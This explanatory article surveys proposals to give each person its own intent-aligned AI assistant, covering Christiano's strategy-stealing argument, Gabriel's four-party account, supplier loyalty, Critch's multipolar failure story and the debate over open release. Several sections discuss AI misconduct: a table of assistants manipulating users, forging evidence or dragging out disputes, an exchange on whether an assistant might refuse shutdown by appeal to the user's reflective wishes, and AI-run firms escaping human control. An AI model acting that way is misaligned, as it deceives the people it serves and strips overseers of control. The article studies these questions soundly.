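# Proposals to give every person or institution its own intent-aligned AI assistant

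## Intent-aligned assistants and the question of who directs them

An AI assistant is a system that advises a person or acts for one; an assistant that carries out tasks on its own is usually called an agent. A number of writers and companies propose that, as these systems grow more powerful, every person should have one that tries to do what that person wants, and several would extend this to firms and public bodies. Proponents include Paul Christiano, who works on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum; Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who write about what happens to citizens when machines replace their labour; and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Their proposals offer an alternative to a future in which every powerful AI system follows a single approved set of values, and to one in which a single company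 or government directs them all.

An assistant's *principal* is the person or institution it acts for. Economists and lawyers use the word for anyone, such as an employer or a shareholder, who delegates a task and then has to worry whether the other party will do it faithfully. It is easy to confuse the question of whether anyone can build an assistant that is faithful to its principal with the question of who gets to be a principal.

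### What intent alignment means

Christiano calls a system *intent aligned* if it is "trying to do what we want it to do", a definition he gave in an interview with Filan (2021) and has used in much the same form since 2018. He fears a world in which machines do almost all the important thinking and pursue goals other than ours. He compared it to a society with ten bad employees for every person, and guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation.

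On Christiano's definition, an assistant is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. An assistant that buys its principal apples because it thinks he likes them is therefore aligned, even if he prefers oranges. Knowing him better would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. The distinction between a mistake and misalignment is less clear when an assistant is badly and persistently wrong about what its principal wants, because from outside it looks much like one that is pursuing something else. The process that produced a system is also not a simple guide to what it is trying to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but few people try to maximise the number of their descendants.

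Intent alignment is also separate from having good values. Suppose a separated father asks his assistant to win him sole custody of his two children. An intent-aligned assistant works as a good family lawyer would, without considering whether he ought to win. It gathers the school records, finds the weak points in the mother's case, drafts the application and tells him frankly how a judge is likely to take it. It may ask whether he really wants sole custody or would settle for the children staying in the same city, because trying to do what he wants includes finding out what that is.

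Now give him an assistant that acts on a moral theory. If the theory is to maximise the welfare of everyone affected, and the mother looks like the better carer, the assistant should work against its own client, or at least go easy on her. If the theory starts from the equal rights of parents, the assistant should press for equal shares whatever either of them wants. The father has a judge where he asked for an advocate, and which judge he gets depends on what the designer believed about ethics. (An assistant that misses the filing deadline is a different case again: incompetent, and possibly as well aligned as one could wish.)

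"What the principal wants" is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several things an AI system might align with, and these differ in the custody case. The father's instruction is to file for sole custody, but he may intend only to stop the children moving away. His revealed preferences, judging by which drafts he picks, favour the nastiest letter. His ideal preferences, the ones he would have if he were calm and well informed, may favour mediation, and his interests may lie in staying on speaking terms with the mother. An assistant might also align with moral values. Intent alignment is closest to following his intention, but an assistant can drift towards doing what it thinks is best for him while its supplier still describes it as doing what he wants.

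### From moral doubt to the question of control

Whoever builds the moral version of the custody assistant must choose a moral theory, and needs to choose the right one. This troubles people who think ethics has a right answer but doubt that anyone has found it. It also troubles people who doubt that there is one right answer, since they would see the designer as merely imposing a taste. Intent alignment addresses both concerns because the designer can leave the question of what is good to whoever directs the system.

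Christiano raised a related worry with Filan about how AI will change the way people think and argue about what they want. People who believe in moral truth can ask whether humanity will still converge on it, and others can ask whether we will be happy with the people we become. In both cases, everyone is part of the process, so nobody can judge from outside that it went wrong. Intent alignment does not remove this worry, because an assistant that is trying to help can still give its principal persuasive but bad arguments without either of them noticing.

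AI developers have also argued for intent-aligned assistants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for the models to pursue on their own. It argues that training them to obey or refuse according to OpenAI's own view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, the models follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through the developers who build on its models to the users. For example, someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without moralizing. Zuckerberg also argues from the diversity of people's values.

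This neutrality is limited. OpenAI justifies the arrangement by the value it places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which is a moral position. It also keeps hard rules that no user can override, so its assistant refuses requests for help with a bomb. Anthropic departs further from pure intent alignment. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, generally ranks being ethical above being helpful, and it allows Claude to refuse even Anthropic as a conscientious objector. The assistants people use today therefore both act for their users and judge what those users ask for, and the companies that supply them choose the balance.

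Moral doubt can give a designer a reason to build a system that follows someone's intent, but it does not determine whose. A designer with no ethical opinions could hand the system to a general. Gabriel had already moved the problem toward this question by arguing that the central challenge is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true ones. Fairness is a matter of who gets a say, and there are broadly three options.

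One option is for a single controller to direct all powerful AI, such as the first state, company, or person to gain control of it. It could enforce rules on everyone and would have no rival to race against. But its moral mistakes would affect everyone, and nobody could stop it if it turned out to be cruel. A second option is to have a few controllers, such as governments or AI companies. Each could check the others to some extent, though everyone else would have to live with whatever they agreed on. The third option is to let many people and institutions each direct their own AI.

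The third option, giving every person or institution its own assistant, has some appeal for anyone unsure which moral views are right. People act on different views, so they won't all make the same mistakes, and a minority that turns out to be right keeps some ability to act on its views. This option also fits the liberal practice of letting people run their own lives. It may also guard against an AI takeover, if Christiano is right to assume that people with aligned systems can copy any strategy that would win lasting influence for unaligned ones.

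Still, the conclusion does not follow from moral doubt alone, because someone unsure about ethics has no particular reason to trust the outcome of millions of assistants each pushing for its own principal. In the custody dispute, the father has an assistant and the mother may have one too, but the children do not, and they depend on a court to look after them. The case for many principals also rests on the political premise that concentrated power is more dangerous than dispersed power. There is a good deal of historical evidence for that premise, but none of it comes from a world in which every private citizen commands a very capable machine.

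### The parties to every assistant

Besides the principal, the assistant and the other people affected by the outcome, the custody case involves the company that developed the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the product. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. The paper lists six ways this can happen, and two more in which someone is harmed and nobody gains. The custody case can illustrate all eight.

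| Who gains | Who loses | In the custody case |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It nudges the father towards a goal that is easier for it to achieve |
| Assistant | Society | It has him circulate false stories because they help it complete its task |
| User | Society | It forges evidence for him against the mother |
| Developer | User | It drags out the dispute so that he keeps paying for the product |
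| Developer | Society | The company sells the same aggressive tool to every parent, and the courts clog up |
| Society | User | The company blocks lawful advice on custody for the sake of some public goal |
| Nobody | User | A fault in the software loses his documents |
| Nobody | Society | Its estimates of who is a fit parent are unfair to a whole group |

The third row shows the disagreement with pure intent alignment. If the father wants forged evidence and the assistant does its best to forge it, the assistant is aligned under Christiano's definition but misaligned according to Gabriel and colleagues. Both can be right because they address different questions. Christiano isolates a technical problem, whereas the four-party account is meant to establish when an assistant is fit to release.

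The table deliberately omits two cases. In the first, the assistant favours the user over the developer, for instance through privacy protections so strong that the company cannot make money. Such an assistant may fail commercially, but that is not necessarily a moral failure. In the second, the assistant puts the user's goals ahead of its own, which raises no moral problem if the assistant has no moral standing. Gabriel and colleagues assume that it has none, while Anthropic says it is uncertain.

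It is hard to say what counts as disproportionate. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may do as they wish so long as they do not harm others, gives little help with custody, where any win for the father is a loss for the mother. Gabriel and colleagues concede that helping one person often harms another, and that an assistant may be somewhat partial towards its user. They use rights to set the limits. The mother has a right to keep her messages private, but no right to win. This is close to how a lawyer works, and to what Anthropic asks of Claude in a negotiation, where it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing that side's interests. The mother is then a *third party*, which means the assistant gives her interests some weight but does not take instructions from her.

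Somebody must still write down the limits, and Gabriel and colleagues want this done through a fair process of public deliberation. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of delegation. He argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet remain misaligned because it serves one group of principals to the detriment of others, a problem that better engineering does not fix. Perfectly loyal assistants could create the same problem if some people's were far stronger than others'.

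### Access and loyalty

Many people can now use an AI assistant on a phone, but they can't easily tell whether it is working on their behalf. The *supplier*, meaning whoever trains, hosts or sells the assistant, retains some control over it throughout. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that the developer of a hosted assistant chooses its behaviour, persona and memory and can revise any of them, while the user cannot inspect the training data or the tests and has no independent way to verify whose interests the system serves. He concludes that developers owe their users duties of the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary, and that a developer can breach them even if no user is harmed. Similarly, a lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side betrays her client even if she wins the case.

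Advertising is the clearest test of who directs an assistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. It found that a thirty-token counter-prompt from the user (a token is a word or part of one) removed the sponsorship effect in every model, although this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. The result is reassuring about the models, but the remedy works only for users who suspect the problem and know what to type. The experiments are evidence of what models can be led to do, not of what products on sale are doing. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the major documented services so far visibly separate labelled advertisements from the answer.

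Commercial pressure on that boundary grows as the product improves. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) observes that a model which understands a shopper's needs better gives better advice and also better information for matching advertisements. A sponsored comparison may then favour a product that suits the shopper less well. In one experiment the paper cites, disclosed advertising also lowered users' trust in the AI, even when it concerned a product they had asked for. OpenAI's stated intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue is useful, but users have to take it largely on trust.

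An assistant's loyalty can be divided even when no advertisers are involved. Anthropic gives Claude three kinds of principal, which Claude generally trusts in this order: Anthropic, the *operators* that build products on Claude, and users. An airline that runs a customer service assistant may instruct Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should comply even if it isn't told why, and the customer may be unable to see the instruction. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's own interests above those of operators and users. This slightly overstates the text, which ranks trust and instructions, says the ranking is not strict, and gives users some entitlements that no operator can override. The difference may matter little to a user who wants his own assistant, because he is still one of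 several principals and usually ranks last.

Some proposals try to avoid this problem by having people run models on their own machines. Lange leaves such cases open, because his argument depends on a developer who retains control. A company cannot quietly revise a copy on someone else's computer, but it still trained that copy, and the owner may be no better able than a user of a hosted model to tell what the training put there.

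### Six questions for any proposal

A proposal to give everyone an assistant has to answer at least these.

1. Who is the principal? The father may be using an assistant that his law firm or his employer has configured, in which case "his" assistant answers to them as well.
2. What does the assistant follow: his literal instructions, his intentions, his wishes on reflection, or somebody's idea of his interests?
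3. Who supplies it, and can the supplier watch him use it, change it under him or take it away?
4. Who pays? Users, advertisers, employers and taxpayers each expect something different for their money, and a father on a free plan may face a mother with a far better paid one.
5. What does the assistant refuse to do, and who wrote the list?
6. What keeps the balance of power, so that no person, firm, state or AI system can overrule all the others? Handing out assistants once does not answer this, since those who start with more money or computing power can use their assistants to get further ahead.

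## Christiano: AI systems that compete on behalf of people

Paul Christiano once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2023 he headed the Alignment Research Center, which worked with the large AI companies on when a model becomes too dangerous to scale up further. That year, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a good world would look like after the arrival of AI that matches people. Christiano described the world he hopes faithful AI systems would make possible. In it, groups of people still compete for money and go to war, but they leave more and more of the work to AI systems because it is no longer worth a person's time.

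### Competition by proxy

In this world, AI systems run competing companies, while Christiano himself would "just invest in some index fund". In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagines AI systems that design and run factories, write most code, handle complicated litigation and make most trades, and that would do the fighting in a war. People who still work in these fields rely heavily on AI advice.

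In Christiano's picture, the AI systems that gather wealth and power work for owners and governments. A company directs the AI that runs it, and a state directs the AI that fights for it. A saver with an index fund is only an indirect principal, because he owns a small stake in many companies but instructs none of them. Someone without savings has no stake at all. Christiano still expects people to be mostly free to consult AI advisers and delegate tasks to agents.

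Christiano told Patel that this is "certainly not the first best world", but he thinks it is the most desirable of the feasible ones. In the very long run, he expects something like a strong world government and very little war, after a long period with many states and economic powers. He mostly thinks about how life could be reasonably good during that period.

### Keeping time to think

Christiano's main reason for preferring this world is timing. He expects AI development to take years unless governments or companies coordinate to slow it, but he thinks people would naturally take generations to decide what should come after present-day humanity. He therefore wants to separate the social transition from the technological one, so that people can build AI that they can safely trust to run a company or fight a war without first settling what kind of beings should inherit the world. He says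 nobody should build a technology if the only way to cope with it is to hand the world over to it. He also denies that the decision about who inherits the world could belong to a company such as Anthropic, since humanity is not collectively engaged in making it.

Christiano has elsewhere described the same aim as separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation is people thinking, arguing and learning from each other about what they want, while competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting. Two rivals could protect their deliberation by agreeing to stop competing, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since whoever grows now has an advantage later. He proposes instead that each rival leave the competing to an AI system that also keeps that rival safe. Once the rivals better understand what they want, they can tell their systems how to use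 any influence the systems have gained.

Christiano admits that competition and deliberation can't be fully separated. Persuasion is part of both, since people need to hear each other's arguments but can also use arguments to manipulate each other. A rival who can change what someone wants doesn't need to defeat that person's assistant. Competition also affects deliberation. Two parties who don't know which of them will end up stronger might readily promise to treat each other with respect, but if they deliberate slowly while their AI systems advance quickly, one may become far stronger before they have agreed on anything.

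Fully decoupling deliberation from competition would also remove a benefit of competition. At present, a community that reasons terribly tends to lose ground to others, but in a decoupled world it would keep its share. Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, suspects that people may only ever have reasoned well under such pressure. He estimated that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a 10 per cent loss from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Both are guesses, but the gap between them matters a good deal for proposals to give each person a loyal assistant and leave them to deliberate alone.

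The picture also requires that the AI systems be tools. Christiano told Patel that if they turned out to be more like people, with wants of their own, using them to run our firms would be a horrifying way to organise society. In that case, he would prefer to stop building such systems until we understand them. He particularly dislikes the compromise in which a company accepts that its systems may be persons but keeps making vast numbers of them for profit.

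### Where destruction is easier than defence

Patel objected that not everybody can have the most advanced capabilities if these include the ability to kill everyone with a new biological weapon. Christiano proposed restricting the activities in which destruction is easier than defence, and gave explosives, biological weapons and guns as examples.

Restrictions could apply to both the physical means and the AI itself. If ordinary people became rich enough to own a factory that makes tanks, the law would have to forbid them to own one, much as it restricts arms production now. People could use AI assistants for nearly anything, but the law would limit some kinds of advice. A ban on asking how to murder a million people, for example, would not be hard to write. Persuasion is again harder to handle, because no clear line separates an ordinary campaign from one with a very good AI adviser.

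These rules would ultimately need international agreements, since a state might use the same technology in war. Governments might negotiate over one danger at a time, or restrict AI more broadly if it creates new dangers too fast for that. Christiano thinks such a regime might last a very long time, but he does not expect it to work forever, because the list of harms will grow and some will come as a surprise. He gave Patel no estimate of how many activities would be restricted. A short list would leave people with a general-purpose assistant that has a few restrictions, but a long one would give whoever maintains it a large say in what everyone's assistant does.

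### The strategy-stealing assumption

Access rules deal with sudden catastrophe, but they do not explain why people would keep their share of the world over the decades in which some AI systems pursue goals that no person holds. Christiano's explanation relies on an assumption he set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games one can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win. If he had one, the first player could make any harmless opening move and then follow the same method himself, and both would win, which is impossible. Christiano's argument has the same flavour, though it falls short of a proof:

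1. Suppose unaligned AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent.
2. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned systems have.
3. Assume that for any strategy by which the unaligned systems could gain influence over the long-run future, a group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it about as much. This is the strategy-stealing assumption.
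4. Then no group should expect to do worse than the unaligned systems, and people as a whole should expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

The groups must acquire *flexible* influence, which is useful for many different ends, so that they can decide later what to do with it. People need this flexibility because they are still working out their goals, whereas an AI that pursues only paperclips has a fixed goal. The assumption is that needing flexibility puts people at little disadvantage. Money is the easiest case, because an aligned system can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds to its principal.

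Wei Dai pointed out that the word "assumption" could mislead here, since the proposal is to work on making the statement true. Christiano replied that he had meant the statement as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal would benefit from a better name.

The effect of a modest failure to keep pace with unaligned systems depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. Unaligned systems might grow by 10 per cent a year and everyone else by 7 per cent, perhaps because people spend more of what they earn or insist on checking what their assistants do. If the unaligned systems started with 1 per cent of the total, their share would rise to about 4 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100, and would reach half after about 166 years.

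| Growth of everyone else, if unaligned systems grow 10% a year | Unaligned share after 50 years | Unaligned share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 51.4% |

People do not get poorer in any of these cases. At 7 per cent growth they are nearly thirty times richer after 50 years, which is one reason they might not notice that they are falling behind. The same shift could take much less than a century, because its speed depends on how often the economy doubles. At 7 per cent growth, the economy doubles about ten times in a century. If AI sped up growth so that everyone else's resources doubled every year, and the unaligned systems kept the same proportional lead, they would reach 14 per cent in about ten years.

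Christiano thinks the gap would be small in practice. In his example, the world on average saves 99 per cent of its income and he saves only 95 per cent, so his share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case.) Taxes usually move much more than that from high savers to low savers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and the human share sinks to a baseline or below if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. Aligned systems can stay competitive if a system that keeps everything faces an expected penalty at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to people. Someone has to impose that penalty, which is easier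 early on, while people still have leverage.

### How the assumption can fail

Christiano listed eleven ways in which strategy-stealing might break down. He thought the most important was that alignment may be too hard. If clever AI can only be made to want paperclips, then building it is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even a system that starts out aligned might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

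Several of the other failures arise because an assistant serves a living person. People need food, air and freedom from plagues, and an AI that needs none of these can threaten them in ways they cannot simply threaten it back (although machines depend on fragile infrastructure of their own). An attacker can also influence an assistant that follows whatever its principal wants by changing what the principal wants, and some ideas may be easier to talk people into than others.

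Bargaining could also favour a minority that does not mind losing everything. It might threaten to wreck the world unless it gets half, and the majority cannot make the same threat because it cares about what it would lose. Actors with simple, unified goals may also find it easier to act together than people who disagree. The list also includes the drift of values between generations and some odd questions about simulated civilisations.

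People also care about things other than long-run influence. If they devote a tenth of their resources to it and unaligned systems devote everything, unaligned systems with 1 per cent of all resources would account for about 9 per cent of those devoted to long-run influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that does not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai called that too glib, arguing that if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could be a large part of what they stood to gain. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who neglect the long-term future, and especially about people who give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

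### When every principal is a small minority

Some strategies, such as favouring people who share your values when choosing whom to work with, work well if such people are common and badly if they are rare. Christiano therefore concluded that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not vice versa. This favours people in his opening example, where they are the 99 per cent.

The argument is much less reassuring for anyone who hopes that a personal assistant will protect them as an individual. It compares groups of similar size, and one person among eight billion is an extremely small group. If resources were divided equally, about eighty million people would have to pool theirs to match an actor with 1 per cent of the world's resources. They could not match it by working separately, because building a chip factory or credibly threatening a government cannot be split into eighty million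 independent tasks. They would have to act together and decide who is in charge, which is the sort of political question that individual assistants seemed to avoid.

The growth arithmetic also applies when the faster-growing party is aligned. A single firm with excellent AI, perfectly loyal to its owner, could start with 1 per cent and outgrow everyone else in the same way. Alignment means that a person ends up with the influence, but it does not determine which person, so very few people could hold the 99 per cent that stays under human control.

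Small principals may also get poor deals. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. A good negotiator does not help much when the other side can deal with someone else. Strategy-stealing therefore gives people collectively a reason to want aligned AI, but does not guarantee that any individual will be protected from the others.

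### Assistants that respect their users' mistakes

Wei Dai's main objection is that an assistant that defers to its user will also defer to the mistakes the user makes in pursuing their own goals. It will therefore do much worse than an assistant that understands those goals and pursues them with superhuman planning, and worse still if unaligned systems can exploit the mistakes. Some good strategies will also be too subtle for the user to understand, so the user will never ask for them. Wei Dai saw a basic tension between *corrigibility* (being correctable) and competitiveness.

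Christiano answered that deferring to a user's short-term preferences does not mean obeying orders such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". He meant something closer to making the user money and keeping him in control of the company, or better, gathering flexible influence for him to use. An assistant with that goal can plan as cleverly as any unaligned system, because the user has not specified the method.

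Wei Dai still thought Christiano seemed to be using "short-term preferences" narrowly when he argued that the assistant was safe and broadly when he argued that it could compete. In earlier writings Christiano had described assistants with far narrower aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano replied that those narrow systems were steps in a training process. The system people would use would learn from a still smarter one, and it would follow *preferences on reflection*, roughly what the user would want if he had thought the matter through. He argued that "short-term preferences" has to mean this because a user often can't tell whether he is in control of a complicated situation, so his wish to stay in control can't be judged only by whether he currently thinks he is.

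Christiano's reply shows how an assistant could be competitive, but it departs from what most people would mean by an assistant doing what they want. He expected that an assistant that understood people well and knew the limits of its knowledge would be right on average when it chose not to defer to its user. Issa Rice, another participant, asked whether a user might still be unhappy with an assistant that his more reflective self would approve of, since the point of reflecting is to change one's mind. Wei Dai later asked whether an assistant would let its user turn it off if it believed that he would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that terms such as "shut down" and "remain in control" must also have the meaning the user would give them on reflection, not in the moment.

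Being right on average is a reasonable standard for an investment manager, but a less comfortable one for a machine that won't switch off when told to. In the earlier custody case, the father would have an assistant that pursues what it takes to be his considered wishes, and he would depend on its trainers to have taught it well what those are. Wei Dai has not shown that the two aims are incompatible, since many people would gladly give a capable agent broad discretion. But the more discretion the assistant has, the less the user's own instructions protect him when it misjudges what he wants.

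### Firms that serve their owners and ruin everyone

Even perfectly loyal AI systems might not be enough if they compete destructively. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist and none dominates.

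In Critch's central story, software reads a company's cash flows and messages, recommends better decisions to its managers, and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade fastest with each other, and together they come to cover mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. It supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Regulators lose track of it, and countries with strict rules loosen them or decline. By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in their interests, nobody can stop the companies, which gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

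Critch then retells the story with different details. Software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves, whereas the companies bypassed them in the first version. The ending is the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. He calls this kind of process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*: it continues if one participant drops out, and it does not much matter who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, he soon rejoins the rest, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than his. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, and Critch wants work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on the AI systems themselves.

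Christiano asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if every company's AI was trying to benefit them. An aligned chief executive, he argued, would compete hard and save a great deal, but hand over the proceeds when the owners asked. It would tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while leading them to an outcome they would hate is a standard example of misalignment. Critch's text gives him some support, since it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices.

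Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them, though it may warn the board of the consequences. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping checks, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. The system follows its principal's instructions at each step. Small imperfections also add up. A system that is 99.99 per cent reliable at each of a million independent steps will almost certainly fail at least once.

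Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side, argued that aligned advisers would warn government officials that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown. He granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably would not. Critch, who was more pessimistic, estimated at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology in a race to the bottom until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

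Christiano is more convincing than Critch on the extinction story. It is hard to see why loyal and competent systems would let their own principals suffocate without a warning that somebody acts on. Critch's more modest claim still holds, because boards can be well informed and still give up control that they would all prefer to keep, just as firms in competitive markets give things up now. How much control they give up depends on how much human checks slow them down, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement of that. Christiano's answer also applies mainly to principals. A company that looks after its shareholders faithfully may have no reason to look after people who own no shares, a worry that later writers have developed under the name of gradual disempowerment.

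### Conditions without a supplier

Christiano says a tolerable future requires AI that is intent aligned in the sense he gave Filan, nearly as competitive as unaligned AI, and subject to law where attack is easier than defence. He does not propose that any company or public body give each person an assistant, and he has no plan for who would pay for the computing power or what someone without money would receive. This is largely because his purpose is technical. He told Patel that on questions of access he was speculating outside his day job.

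Christiano says little about suppliers, and most of it concerns what they should not do. He said an AI company should build the technology in a way that does not commit humanity to a single course. This limits a company's ability to decide the future for everyone, but a company that fully complied could still sell its best systems only to the highest bidders, or withdraw them from a customer it dislikes.

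## Open release: making models anyone can run and change

Open release removes some of the supplier's power over a hosted assistant, which Christiano's picture leaves intact. The developer publishes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run, alter and keep a copy. Strictly, "open source" would also require the training code and data, so most of these systems are better called *open-weight* models. Their advocates use the two terms loosely.

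### OpenAI's founding argument

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents, but it did not promise to release every model. On distribution, the early text that Conn reposted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and the passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both say "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

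Sam Altman, who chaired the laboratory with Elon Musk, went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. He said anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and people who adapted it would not have to share their changes. Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AI systems would probably restrain a bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of one system far stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said many AIs were probably better than a few.

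On this view, giving everyone a personal AI is a safety measure as well as a matter of liberty. The argument resembles Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption and can fail in similar ways, for instance if attack is far easier than defence.

### The objections of Alexander and Bostrom

The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted much of the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought that it skipped a step. Musk and Altman were discussing who would use a superhuman AI as though using one were easy, when nobody yet knew how to build one that would serve its user. Alexander wrote that we should be overjoyed if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, since that is more control than we have any right to expect.

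Alexander's main worry was a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race, so the hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless developer in the world determines how fast AI is deployed. Alexander thought this would be especially dangerous if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond people within weeks, because a balance among many owners wouldn't have time to form. He conceded that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense if progress were slow and the systems were easy to adjust.

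The record so far supports OpenAI's founders more than Alexander on the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on that index, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158, with dozens of models from competing companies in between. Progress has been quick, but without a leap within a month. Such a leap could still come, for instance if AI systems take over most AI research.

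Alexander also doubted that concentrated control was much of a danger. He argued that software costs almost nothing to copy and that governments break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. Neither point is very reassuring now, because a large model uses expensive computing power for every answer, even if the copy was free, and a government may itself be the party accumulating power.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the control problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever commands those systems to use them for the common good. He argued that openness makes the control problem harder because it makes the race between developers closer. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system is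 ready. A developer a year ahead could take the six months and keep its lead, but one a month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Openness helps with the political problem in one respect, by making it less likely that a single developer monopolises the benefits. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data, so influence follows existing wealth. Bostrom did not think this was clearly bad, since some people would rather have existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens in charge, in proportion to what they already have, than whichever laboratory happened to succeed. He also described an opposite case, in which computers are plentiful, the last missing piece is an idea, and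 a tiny group could win by combining that idea with the openly shared work. Neither outcome would satisfy someone who wants each person to have a comparable assistant.

Bostrom doubted that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check. Their rivalry might do nothing for people, just as rivalry among early humans did little for other hominid species. AIs copied from one template may also share a flaw, and openness makes this more likely because different developers build on the same code. He said the idea could work if each owner gave an AI a different goal, no AI or coalition could seize control, and the AIs competed for customers much as companies do. Even then, he thought a state might have to enforce the law. Without one, people might side with a strong power in the hope of safety, as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did.

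These objections apply differently to today's open models. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of code and research ideas, but a company that publishes a model's weights often keeps its data and much of its method private. The objection about racing is therefore weaker, because a rival who downloads the weights gets the current model without everything needed to build the next one. The objection about shared flaws is stronger, because everyone starts with a copy of the same model. A million people could each adapt it to their own wishes and still have assistants that fail in the same way at the same time.

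OpenAI's leaders soon moved towards the objectors' position. In an email of January 2016, which OpenAI made public in 2024 during its dispute with Musk, its research director Ilya Sutskever discussed Alexander's essay and concluded that the laboratory should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, not that OpenAI had to share the science. Altman later added, in a post quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI still offers wide access, as it promised at its founding, but its main models are now available only as a service and on its terms. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, but not those of GPT-5, which it launched two days later and which scores about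 nine points higher on Epoch AI's index.

### LeCun's case: assistants as a press

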